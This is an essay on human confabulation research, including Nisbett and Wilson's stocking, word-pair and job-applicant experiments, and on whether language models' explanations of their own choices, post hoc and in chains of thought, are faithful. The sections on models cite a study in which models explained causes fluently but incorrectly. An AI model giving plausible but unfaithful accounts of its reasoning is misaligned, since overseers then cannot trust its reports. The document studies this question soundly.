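# The shared-theory account of human confabulation and language model explanations

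## Where an answer to "why did you do that?" can come from

A woman drives past two restaurants to eat at a Thai place across town. When a friend asks why, she says, "I like the food there." Listeners mostly accept such explanations because they assume the speaker is in a position to know. Psychologists and philosophers have disputed that assumption for decades. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that such answers mostly come from common beliefs about what causes the behavior. The dispute now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also answer when a user asks why they chose something, and they learned to do so largely from text that people wrote.

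It is a little odd that people give these answers so easily. In an example that Nisbett and Wilson borrow from the psychologist George Miller, someone asked for their mother's maiden name recalls it immediately, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only "I don't know, it just came to me." Yet the same person will fluently explain why they took a job or dislike a colleague. Either people can observe the processes behind their choices but not those behind their memory, or the fluent explanations come from somewhere else.

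### Introspection, self-inference and shared theories

The woman may have learned her reason by introspection, a route to her own mental states or processes that other people do not have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), a process counts as introspection only if it yields judgments about a mind (and not, at least directly, about the outside world), about one's own mind only, and about what is going on now or was going on a moment ago. Philosophers disagree about whether it must also be direct, take effort, and detect a state that already existed. Because of the time limit, if the friend asks the next day, the woman can no longer introspect the decision, only whatever memory of it she has now.

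Suppose she noticed a craving for green curry as she started the car. She could plausibly know about the craving by introspection. It is a further claim that the craving caused her to drive across town, and most of the dispute is about causal claims like this one. Even the theorists who most strongly emphasize the similarity between knowing oneself and knowing others accept some special access to things like sensations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says complete parity between the two is probably impossible to defend.

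She may instead have worked out the answer by self-inference, treating her visible behavior as evidence, as an outsider could. She remembers no craving, but she has made this trip four times in a month, and people do not usually do that for food they dislike. The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people often come to know their own attitudes this way, particularly when inner signals are weak.

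Nisbett and Wilson recount an experiment by Bem and his colleague McConnell. In studies of this type, people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who believe they chose freely to write it typically move toward the position in the essay, while those whom the experimenter coerced or paid heavily do not. Bem and McConnell also asked participants what they had thought a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately, but the people whose opinions had moved reported that they had held the new opinion all along. This fits Bem's theory of self-inference well, since an onlooker who watched someone freely argue for a position would conclude that the person believed it. It also fits Leon Festinger's rival theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people revise an attitude to relieve the discomfort of having acted against it without good reason, because that revision could also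 go unnoticed.

A third possibility is that the friend's question calls up a belief that nearly everyone in the woman's culture holds, that people pick restaurants for the food. This belief is a causal theory, meaning an often unstated belief that a certain kind of thing produces a certain kind of response. She could answer from it without drawing on a feeling or a record of past trips, and a stranger who had never met her could give the same answer. The boundary with self-inference is blurry in practice, because getting from "four trips" to "I like the food" already takes some theory about why people make trips, but self-inference also requires facts about this particular woman.

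All of these routes lead to the same answer, which may be true whichever one she took. If she does go for the food, the shared theory gives her the correct answer because she happens to be typical. If she goes out of habit, left over from years when she lived next door, the theory gives her the wrong answer, and the count of her trips probably does too. Introspection can also mislead her, since she could feel a real craving and be wrong to think it is why she goes.

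A person also can't tell where her answer came from by how it felt. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that people learn even their own beliefs and desires by applying a theory of how minds work. Her evidence is that young children who have just fallen for a trick can't report their own earlier false belief until they are old enough to attribute a false belief to someone else. Adults feel that they see their own mental states directly, which Gopnik attributes to an "illusion of expertise", like that of a strong chess player who sees that a move is good without sensing the theorizing behind the judgment. Other researchers contest the developmental evidence, but the point about expertise can stand without it, because fast, practiced inference would feel like direct sight anyway.

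### Confabulation

Clinicians used the word "confabulation" for sincere but baseless accounts, a symptom of disorders that damage memory, before psychologists applied it to healthy people. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who correctly reports that he is married with four children but says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he replies, falsely, that he adopted them. He is filling a gap with an explanation that fits his other beliefs.

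Research on split-brain patients comes closer to the question of reasons. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to relieve severe epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech, and anything that appears briefly on the left side of the visual field goes first to the right half. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a patient who could read with both halves but speak only with the left. Experimenters showed the words "stand up" to the right half, and he stood. When they asked him aloud why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." An onlooker who hadn't seen the command might well have given the same explanation.

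LeDoux and colleagues call this obviously pure confabulation, because the speaking half of the brain never received the instruction. That may be slightly too strong. According to *Visual integration across fixation*, which reports experiments on a split-brain patient known as DDC, evidence is accumulating that such patients can say that something appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field. But reading a command requires much more than detecting a flash, and the patient's answer about stretching contained no trace of a command. The example is valuable mainly because the experimenters knew the cause of the action, having given the instruction themselves.

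In the wider sense, a person confabulates when they sincerely explain their own behavior without relying on access to its causes, whether or not they have a brain injury. Some researchers also require the explanation to be false. Bortolotti argues for defining confabulation by its poor grounding, because someone without the relevant evidence can still be right by accident. On her definition, the woman at the Thai restaurant confabulates if she bases her answer only on common belief, even if she does go for the food. Self-inference is harder to classify, because four trips in a month are at least some evidence that she likes the food.

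Confabulation differs from lying because the speaker is sincere. The woman would be lying to her friend if she went to the restaurant to see a waiter and praised the curry to hide that. Confabulation is harder to distinguish from ordinary error, and Bortolotti does so with three imaginary shoppers. Each picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says that it was the brightest.

- Sylvia really did think that it looked brightest and chose it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings and right about herself, so she has made a mistake without confabulating.
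- Roberto chose it because of where it lay, without realizing it, and brightness is merely the reason that came to mind when someone asked. He confabulates, and he also comes away with a new false belief about the stockings.
- Swati, too, chose by position, but she hears the question as a request for a good reason to buy that pair. She is offering a justification and makes no claim about what moved her. It is a poor justification, since the pairs are the same.

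Sylvia's case is less secure than it looks, since the pair may have seemed brightest to her only because of its position. If so, she knows why she chose it but not why she believed it was the brightest. How far back an explanation must go to count as well grounded is partly a matter of choice. Swati's case is a reason for caution about every kind of evidence in this area, because "why?" is ambiguous and a person who answers a different question has not necessarily failed at self-knowledge.

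The distinction also matters in hiring. Bortolotti gives the example of a company director who says she hired Tim over Arya because he had more relevant experience and presented himself more confidently, although Arya matched him in both. If bias drove the choice, the director is wrong about her own reasons and has also acquired a false belief about Arya.

### How a language model produces an explanation

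A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behavior depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weights at anywhere from millions to over a trillion.

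Training starts from random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code, and adjust the weights so that the model gives higher probability to whichever token actually comes next. The quantity to increase is

$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

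where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and $\Theta$ stands for all the weights. If a shopper once wrote online "I bought it because it was cheaper," the model does well on that sentence by giving those words high probability. Whether the shopper was right about the reason makes no difference to the sum.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further to act as an assistant. They use example instructions paired with suitable responses, including step-by-step solutions written by stronger models. They also tune it to preferences, commonly by training a separate reward model to approximate human judgments of which responses are better, then training the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics and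 code, they can reward answers that pass an objective check. A person who rates an explanation during this training sees the explanation but usually not the computation that produced the answer it explains.

Once the assistant is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. It writes one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Each run produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which are the assistant's working state for that text.

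Suppose a user asks an assistant to pick one of two restaurants, it picks the Thai one, and the user asks why. The model receives the whole conversation as input, including its own earlier answer, and predicts what comes next. In principle, it has a counterpart to every source the woman could use. It might draw on the activations that shaped the choice, since in the standard design later steps can still use information from the activations at earlier positions. It might infer from the transcript what would account for the pick. Or it might produce the reason that people typically give for choosing a restaurant. A different model could do the last two just as well from the same transcript.

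The model writes its answer to the user's "why?" after making the choice, so this post hoc explanation cannot have influenced it. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. "The Thai place is closer and has better reviews, so I'll pick that" becomes part of the input from which the model then predicts its pick, so it can affect the outcome. But the weights may already make the Thai place so likely that any reasoning would have ended there, or the pick may depend on something the reasoning omits, such as which restaurant the user listed first. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's explanation matches what determined its answer, and the term applies to both kinds of text. Some systems remove the chain of thought from the conversation before the next turn, so the model has to explain its choice without seeing that earlier reasoning.

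A sensible-sounding explanation is weak evidence of faithfulness. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers and machine-learning settings and explain why their changes should work. When the models could observe little of what determined the result, their rate of success was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. When they could observe a lot, the rate of correct explanation was higher by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both settings. The study covered only two technical domains, and the explanations were about software rather than the models' own reasons, but the results show that a model can explain causes fluently and still get them wrong.

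A speaker's sincerity doesn't show which source an explanation came from, since Henry was sincere. Checking the explanation against the facts helps only when someone knows the real cause independently, as the experimenters did with the split-brain patient. Even a correct explanation might come from a shared theory that happened to fit. Ruling that out also requires finding out how well an outsider with the same theory, but no access to the speaker's mind, would have explained the action.

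## Stockings and detergents: the 1977 experiments and the theory drawn from them

An experimenter can establish what caused someone's behavior without seeing into their mind. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a hint before a puzzle, and the people who get it solve the puzzle twice as often. The hint must have helped, even if the solvers later say it didn't. In much of the evidence in Nisbett and Wilson, an experimenter changes one feature of a situation, measures how responses shift, and asks the participants what influenced them. The method shows how the hint affected the group, but usually not which solvers needed it.

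### Cords, bystanders and a fake pill

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. Nobody could hold one cord and reach the other, but the room was full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and people easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord. Maier kept asking for another, but most people couldn't find the fourth, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he wandered around the room. People then typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

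When he asked how the idea had come to them, they said things like "It just dawned on me." One participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned the moving cord.

Maier also showed some people a decoy before the real hint. He twirled a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them credited the decoy and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the third who correctly reported the real hint were also guessing about what would help. This is reasonable but not certain, because the people who saw the decoy were not the ones who reported the real hint correctly, and a misleading event can displace a genuine memory.

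In work published in 1970, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room were less likely to help when more people could hear it. They asked participants in every way they could think of whether the others had influenced them, and participants kept denying it. People who only read a description of the experiments also predicted that the presence of others would not affect them or anyone else. Participants and readers may have made the same mistake because they shared a theory about why people help. But as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge, both groups also had a motive to deny that something as trivial as a few bystanders could affect whether people help someone in distress.

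In an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, participants took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some first swallowed a fake pill that would supposedly cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, the usual effects of shocks. The researchers expected these participants to blame the pill for the feelings and therefore tolerate more current. They tolerated four times as much as people who had only the shocks to blame. When the experimenter asked why he had taken so much, a typical participant said that he used to build radios as a boy and had maybe gotten used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had blamed the pill for their symptoms. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, participants typically thought that many people probably did reason that way, but that they had not.

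The researchers could be wrong about the blame. But what they told participants about the pill caused the difference between the groups, and the participants didn't mention it in their explanations.

### The new demonstrations

These experiments involved deception, a spatial puzzle or a morally loaded choice. Nisbett and Wilson wanted cases closer to daily life, so they ran a series of small studies in which participants clearly noticed both the possible influence and their own response, and mostly had little pride at stake.

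The stocking study was originally an attempt to manipulate the smell of clothes, but the manipulation failed. In what they presented as a consumer survey, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality, and why. The rightmost pair was chosen over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the percentages from a fuller report that Wilson and Nisbett published in 1978: 12, 17, 31 and 40, from left to right. That is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people, compared with 13 each in an even split. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only once or twice in a hundred tries.

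No one volunteered position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried look. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that people chose the rightmost one much more often than chance would predict.

In another study, 81 male psychology students memorized a list of word pairs and later took a word association test. One pair was "ocean-moon," and one item on the test asked for a detergent. The researchers expected the pair to make "Tide" more likely, and it did. Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the target word rose from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one when explaining an answer. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, or "My mother uses Tide," or that they liked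 the box.

Some of these reasons may well be true. About 10% of students would have given the target word without memorizing any pair, so perhaps half of those who gave it after memorizing the pair would have done so anyway, and a mother's laundry habits could be why they thought of Tide. The other half probably wouldn't have given the word without the pair, yet hardly anyone mentioned the pair as a reason.

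When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said that they had probably had an effect. To check whether this was insight, Nisbett and Wilson calculated a ratio for each target word:

$$\text{awareness ratio} = \frac{\text{students who reported an influence}}{\text{students whom the pair influenced (estimated)}}$$

They estimated the denominator, the number of students a word pair had influenced, by subtracting the number who gave the target without the pair from the number who gave it with the pair. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody noticed a real influence, and for others more than twice as many students claimed to have been influenced as probably had been. With only 81 students, the denominator must have averaged eight or fewer, so a few students could change the ratio a lot. Still, the ratios provide no evidence that the students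 who said yes knew which pairs had worked.

In a study of first impressions, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful of his students, but his looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that how much they liked him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, saying that these traits had made them like him less.

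Participants also said they were influenced by things that had no measurable effect. In one study, 152 students read a selection from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown while washing her. Some copies lacked a description of the baby's messy crib, some lacked a description of the baby, and some lacked both. Neither passage detectably changed the emotional impact that readers reported, and mean ratings differed by less than 0.1 on a 7-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. The researchers also showed students the passages missing from their copies and asked what effect those passages would have had. Their predictions almost exactly matched what the other students had reported.

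Showing that something has no effect is harder than showing that it has one. If the groups were equal in size, each comparison set about 76 readers against another 76, which might be too few to reveal a small increase. Some of the 86% may also have meant that the crib passage added only a little. The match between the two groups of readers doesn't depend on whether the passages had an effect, because it concerns only what people said about them.

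The last studies were similar. While 90 students watched a documentary, some heard a power saw in the hall and others saw the film out of focus. Neither disturbance had a detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one rating. Most of those who saw the blurry picture said, correctly, that it hadn't affected their ratings, and Nisbett and Wilson call this their only demonstration of reasonably good accuracy. In a study of 75 students, a promise that electric shocks would do "no permanent damage" didn't change how much shock they predicted they would take, though most said it had. In another, 60 students saw an example and guessed how people in general would behave in an experiment. They said they had relied moderately on the example, whether it had strongly affected their guesses or hadn't affected them at all.

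### From shared errors to a theory

When the researchers described the word-pair study to outsiders, the outsiders' guesses about which pairs would matter correlated positively with what the students had reported. Both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' real effects. Students and outsiders probably made the same mistakes because they drew on the same source, which the outsiders could use without access to the students' minds. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this match more directly in an experiment about a job applicant.

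According to Nisbett and Wilson, people draw on a stock of causal theories to explain their choices. Suppose someone asks a shopper whether the sheerness of the stockings affected her choice. She judges how plausible it is that sheerness would make someone prefer a pair of stockings, rather than remembering what part it played in her own choice. She finds it very plausible, so she says yes. She applies the same test to position and says no. She could have made both judgments before she saw the stockings.

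An open question such as "why did you choose that pair?" is harder to answer, because she has to think of a possible cause before she can judge it. She starts with the explanations her culture supplies for that kind of behavior. If none fits, she looks for something that seems related to what she did.

Nisbett and Wilson compare this to a shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described. People estimate how likely someone is to be a librarian by how well that person fits the stereotype, and ignore how few librarians there are. Similarly, people judge whether something caused a response by how well it fits their idea of a typical cause.

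The theories could come from several places:

- A culture may have explicit rules. A driver says he stopped because the light changed, and a card player says she played a trump because she had no cards in the suit that was led.
- A culture may also supply theories that nobody has to spell out, such as that flowers please the person who receives them, or that a ballplayer endorses an aftershave because the company paid him.
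- A person may have noticed that two things go together. A golfer thinks he is grouchy today because he didn't break 100, since he is always grouchy when that happens.
- For an unfamiliar combination, a person may go by whether the cause and the response have similar associations. Someone might blame a gloomy painting for a gloomy mood without ever having noticed that paintings affect her.

Only the golfer's theory comes from his own history, and Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even beliefs like his are based much on observation. They cite experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman in which people missed strong correlations they had no reason to expect and saw expected correlations that weren't there.

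The theories may be true. Shoppers surely choose some stockings for their sheerness, but the four pairs in the experiment were identical, so a shopper who cites sheerness is applying a sound theory to the wrong case.

Nisbett and Wilson also give the example of a man who enjoyed a party. When a friend asks why, he says, "I liked the people at the party." They suspect that he has asked himself why people enjoy parties in general and come up with the obvious answer. He then quickly checks his private information to confirm that his six worst enemies weren't there. This gives him an advantage over an outsider, who doesn't know who his enemies are. But on this account he can't observe how the guests affected his enjoyment any better than the outsider can.

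The theory predicts that people's explanations will generally be accurate when the real cause comes easily to mind and seems plausible, and when few other plausible candidates are available. If a stranger hits someone, the victim will correctly say that this is why he dislikes the stranger, because the blow was hard to miss and is an obvious reason for dislike. Nisbett and Wilson apply the same account to the modest accuracy of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. These experts had some idea of how heavily they weighed each test score or financial indicator, but they had also learned rules about how they should weigh them, so a fair test needs to control for these causal theories.

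The theory predicts that people will tend to be wrong about influences that seem too mechanical to matter, such as the order in which they saw things or what they had just been looking at. They will neglect the setting unless someone asks about it, and may then give it too much credit, as they did with the power saw. They will overlook things that didn't happen, so a woman may sense that a colleague dislikes her without realizing that she has this impression because he never says hello. They probably also underrate tone of voice and posture, which are harder to put into words than speech. And they expect big effects to have big causes. Insomniacs whom Nisbett and Michael Storms interviewed blamed stress or even neurosis for their sleeplessness, and overlooked overheated rooms and irregular hours.

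The theory also implies that explanations become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget what was there and fill the gaps with what is typical of such situations. Nisbett and Wilson do not test this. In almost all of their evidence, researchers questioned people within seconds or minutes of the response.

### Why it feels like introspection

People don't feel that they are judging plausibility when they explain themselves. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this largely to a confusion between the content of the mind and the processes that produce it. A person has private knowledge of her own history, what she is attending to and what she is currently sensing, and she knows more than any observer about her emotions, evaluations and plans. Because she knows so much about what is in her mind, she can easily assume that she also observes how one thing in it leads to another.

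The professor who pictured monkeys is an example. He probably did have the image, and it may even have helped, but it was an intermediate result. It doesn't explain how his mind got from a moving cord to monkeys, or from monkeys to a weight on a string. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson similarly claimed to know exactly how he had recalled his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same, but that doesn't explain how he recalled his uncle's name.

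The distinction between content and process is useful, but the boundary can shift. Whenever someone correctly reports a step in their thinking, a skeptic can call that step content and place the process in the gaps between steps. If every reportable step counts as content, then by definition no one can report a process, and no experiment can test whether they can. Experiments can test the narrower claim that people can't accurately say which of several things affected a response, and by how much.

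People also rarely find out that they were wrong. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide that the stress exhausted him. Nisbett and Wilson add that it would be frightening to know no more about how one's own mind works than a well-informed outsider does. They expect people to feel most certain when the possible causes are few, noticeable and plausible, even if none of them had any effect.

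Their account allows that a person can sometimes explain his own reactions better than an outsider can. A man may know that he can't stand strangers who slap him on the back, though most people wouldn't mind. He may know that he wasn't paying attention to the music, or that he came to the party to meet someone. An 18-year-old who says that a loud band made a party better is probably right, while a 40-year-old imagining the same party would expect the band to spoil it. But the 40-year-old could probably still predict the 18-year-old's answer if he knows what young people like.

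Nisbett and Wilson think that explanations based on personal quirks of this kind are rare, and that most people share their causal beliefs with their neighbors. They don't provide evidence for this, which matters because if people often rely on private facts about their habits and intentions, their explanations could regularly be better than an outsider's, even if nobody can observe a mental process. Private facts can also mislead, since something that happened to be on a person's mind may seem more important than it was.

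### How far the demonstrations support the theory

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The error rate in these studies therefore doesn't measure how often people are wrong when they explain why they took a job or married someone. Their attempt to select such situations mostly failed, however. Most of the things they expected to influence participants had no effect, many they expected to be ineffective did have one, and their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The theory would predict roughly this for psychologists who share their participants' beliefs about causes.

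Nisbett and Wilson raise several other problems. The factor the experimenters changed may have been necessary for a response without being sufficient, so a student who pointed to his mother's detergent may have named a more important cause than the word pair. Shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In the studies of ineffective factors, participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted to hear about an influence. They also accept that people might do better if they were interrupted during the process or trained to observe it. Given these concessions, the conclusion of Wilson and Nisbett's 1978 report seems a little strong. It described participants' reports as highly inaccurate and suggested that research relying on such reports may have little value as a guide to what influences people.

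In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks raise a more specific objection to the stocking study, taking up an argument that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made in 1978. They hold that to test awareness fairly, researchers must ask about what triggered the decision at the moment of choice, not about its earlier causes. For example, someone might order spinach because she thinks it is healthy, and think so because of something her mother told her decades ago. If she cites her belief but has forgotten her mother's advice, she still knows why she ordered the spinach.

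Position may have worked in the same indirect way. The shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time from left to right, as Wilson and Nisbett confirmed. They may have preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. With four identical pairs, that rule leads to the last one, and position matters only because it sets the order of inspection. A shopper who used the rule could truthfully say that she had judged by quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who sees apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice of apartment.

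The objection weakens the stocking study considerably, but the rule is a conjecture, because the interviewers never asked shoppers how they had compared the pairs. If everyone had followed it strictly, all 52 would have chosen the rightmost pair, and only about 21 did. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, that shoppers habitually hold off on the first items they see. The two sides mainly disagree about what the denials show.

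A shopper who says position made no difference is wrong, because fewer people would have chosen the same pair of stockings if it had been on the left. But if she says she chose the pair because it seemed the best, she may be right, like the imaginary shopper Sylvia.

It's also unfair to ask people why they chose one of several identical things. Asking this prompts them to name a difference in quality, and any difference they named had to be wrong because there was none. They might do much better when there is a real difference to report. The nightgowns did differ, which is one reason to regret that the stockings became the famous case.

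*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further in defending introspection. It argues that skeptics who rely on the stocking study look for knowledge of what caused a decision process, when the proper target of introspection is the process itself. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning, or with looking back on the decision afterward. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help much with the question people actually ask, "Why did you choose that pair?", which is about causes and nearly always comes after the choice.

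Newell and Shanks's objection has less force against the other studies. A student who said that "Tide" just came to mind would have accurately reported what happened at the moment of choice. Most students offered a reason instead, and nothing suggests that they had been thinking of their mothers' laundry. In the teacher study, the students' dislike of the man seems to have directly influenced how they rated his accent, but they denied that it had. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks are right that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence for unconscious influence, but that they understate how much evidence there is.

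Later research on the position effect has produced mixed results. At a Japanese university cafeteria, Nakajima and colleagues estimated that diners took an average of 66 pairs of chopsticks from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right. In Japanese supermarkets that displayed a product in four rows, shoppers took 127, 143, 165 and 181 items from left to right, a much weaker preference than the one for stockings. But in an earlier study of California supermarkets, shoppers took 52% of items from the middle of three rows. Another group of researchers found a rightward preference for athletic socks only when people were in a hurry. In *Preferring the One in the Middle*, Rodway, Schepman and Lambert arranged five identical pairs of socks vertically and found that people preferred the center pair.

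Which hand people use may explain part of this. In an earlier experiment that Nakajima and colleagues describe, researchers put a blood pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms, which led them to pick items from a shelf with a particular hand. Participants using the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left hand took 63% from the leftmost. Comparing each item with the one before it wouldn't produce that reversal by itself, though picking items off a shelf is a different task from judging their quality.

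So there is no general law that people prefer the item on the right, but the 1977 argument requires only that position affected those shoppers. Researchers in the cafeteria and supermarket studies recorded what people took but didn't ask them why, so those studies don't test whether people deny that position influenced their choice. Repeats of the word-pair and Updike studies are harder to find.

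If people deny the effect of position because it seems implausible, outsiders should fail to predict it. In a follow-up, *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found that the rightward preference appeared only in a specific spatial arrangement, and that people could predict it correctly if they had enough help imagining the situation. They take this to support the view that people predict others' choices by simulating them, that is, by putting themselves in the other person's place. Outsiders may therefore be able to use more than a causal theory. Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders may have repeated the participants' mistakes partly because they had only brief descriptions from which to imagine the situation.

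## The job applicant: comparing people's reports with outsiders' guesses

In several of the 1977 studies, outsiders made the same mistakes as the participants, but the comparison between the two groups was mostly a side result. Nisbett and Bellows designed an experiment around this comparison and published it the same year. Nisbett and Wilson rest much of their case on that experiment.

### The application file

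The participants, all women, each read what they believed was the file of a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis intervention center. It was long, and included a letter of recommendation and a detailed report of her interview with the center's director. The researchers varied five facts:

- The file made clear that the applicant was physically attractive, or didn't mention her looks.
- It gave her superb academic credentials, or didn't mention any.
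- It said that she had spilled a cup of coffee over the interviewer's desk, or left this out.
- It said that she had been in a serious car accident, or left this out.
- The researchers told the participant that she would soon meet this applicant, or that she would meet a different one.

The researchers used every combination of facts, for a total of 32 versions. Readers who learned about the coffee were therefore no more likely than the others to learn about the credentials, so the researchers could measure each fact's effect separately.

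Each participant then rated how much she liked the applicant, how sympathetic the applicant would be toward clients' problems, how intelligent she was, and how flexible she would be in dealing with clients. Finally, the participant said how much each fact she had come across had raised or lowered each rating. The researchers compared these reports with the true effects, which they calculated from the ratings. For example:

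$$\text{effect of coffee on liking} = \text{mean liking with coffee} - \text{mean liking without coffee}$$

A separate group of observers read one-line summaries instead of a file. For example, they read that someone was quite physically attractive, then answered questions like "How would that influence how much you would like the person?"

Nisbett and Bellows predicted that participants would explain their intelligence ratings much better than their other ratings, because the culture has clearer ideas about what shows intelligence than about what makes someone likable or flexible. They also predicted that observers would match participants' accuracy on each rating, whether that was high or low. They chose some of the combinations because earlier work had found implausible-sounding influences, such as people rating a stranger more favorably on several traits if they expect to meet her.

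They measured agreement with correlations. A correlation of 1 means two lists of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls.

| Judgment | Reports and observers' guesses | Reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

For intelligence, the observers' guesses correlated .98 with the true effects, so people who had read one line about each fact did as well as people who had just made the judgment. For the other three judgments, Nisbett and Wilson describe the participants' accuracy as "literally nil" and say the observers' accuracy was very similar.

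It may seem odd that two groups can agree so well while both are wrong. These invented numbers for liking show how it can happen:

| Fact | Participants' reports | Observers' guesses | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Superb credentials | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Spilled coffee | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Car accident | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Expected meeting | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The reports and guesses correlate at .97. The coffee helped the applicant slightly and the expected meeting helped her most, but both groups believed that the coffee counted against her and that the meeting made no difference. The reports therefore correlate at −.23 with the true effects, and the guesses at −.21.

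A correlation measures how closely two patterns match, regardless of their size. If participants had overstated every influence threefold, their reports would still correlate perfectly with the true effects. The .94 for intelligence therefore means that they knew roughly which facts had mattered more than others, but not necessarily how much any of them had mattered.

### The observer test

The reasoning behind the comparison goes back to Bem, who wrote in 1967 that if people's reports about themselves don't differ from observers' reports, nobody needs to assume that the people are drawing on privileged knowledge. Psychologists had counted a person as aware of an influence if she reported it correctly. Nisbett and Wilson build on Bem's reasoning to define awareness more strictly, requiring her report to be more accurate than that of an observer who has only a general description of the situation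 and the response.

The stricter definition changes how to read older research. In experiments that began with Joel Greenspoon in the 1950s, people said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "uh huh" or "good" after each word of a certain kind, such as a plural noun. People began to say more plural nouns. Early researchers reported that participants didn't know why, but later researchers questioned participants more thoroughly and found that everyone who had learned could identify the connection. These participants were aware of it under the old definition, but under the new one their answers show very little about awareness, because the "uh huh" was almost the only thing that happened in the room and anyone who heard about the experiment would suspect the connection. In a 1969 study, Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer hid the connection by letting the participant believe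 that he was the experimenter. Participants then did not report it even when questioned extensively.

The observer test compares participants and observers on both accuracy and errors, and the comparison of errors is more informative. Two students who each score 60% on an exam may have studied from different books, but if they also give the same wrong answers to the same questions, they probably used the same notes. Similarly, the intelligence results can't show where the participants' reports came from, because a participant who could observe how the credentials had affected her would have given the same answer as an observer who knew only that credentials suggest intelligence. The results for liking are better evidence for a shared theory. If participants had tried and failed to observe their own reactions, there would be no obvious reason for their errors to match those of people who had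 never seen the file.

Shared errors can have other causes, though. Both groups may have wanted to look fair or interpreted the question in the same unintended way. The observers may also have imagined the situation instead of applying a theory.

When participants do better than observers, the result is also ambiguous, because participants may be relying on private facts. A participant whose brother died in a car accident may correctly say that the applicant's accident strongly affected how she felt about the applicant, but an observer who knew about the brother might have said the same. She would have privileged access to a fact about her history, but not necessarily to the process that produced her judgment. To test whether people can observe that process, researchers would have to give observers every relevant private fact, which is hardly possible.

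The strict criterion can also miss real awareness. When observers score .98, participants have almost no room to do better, however well they know their own minds. The criterion is a sensible way to decide whether a report is evidence of introspection, but failing it doesn't show that a person lacks introspection.

### The stockbroker and his neighbor

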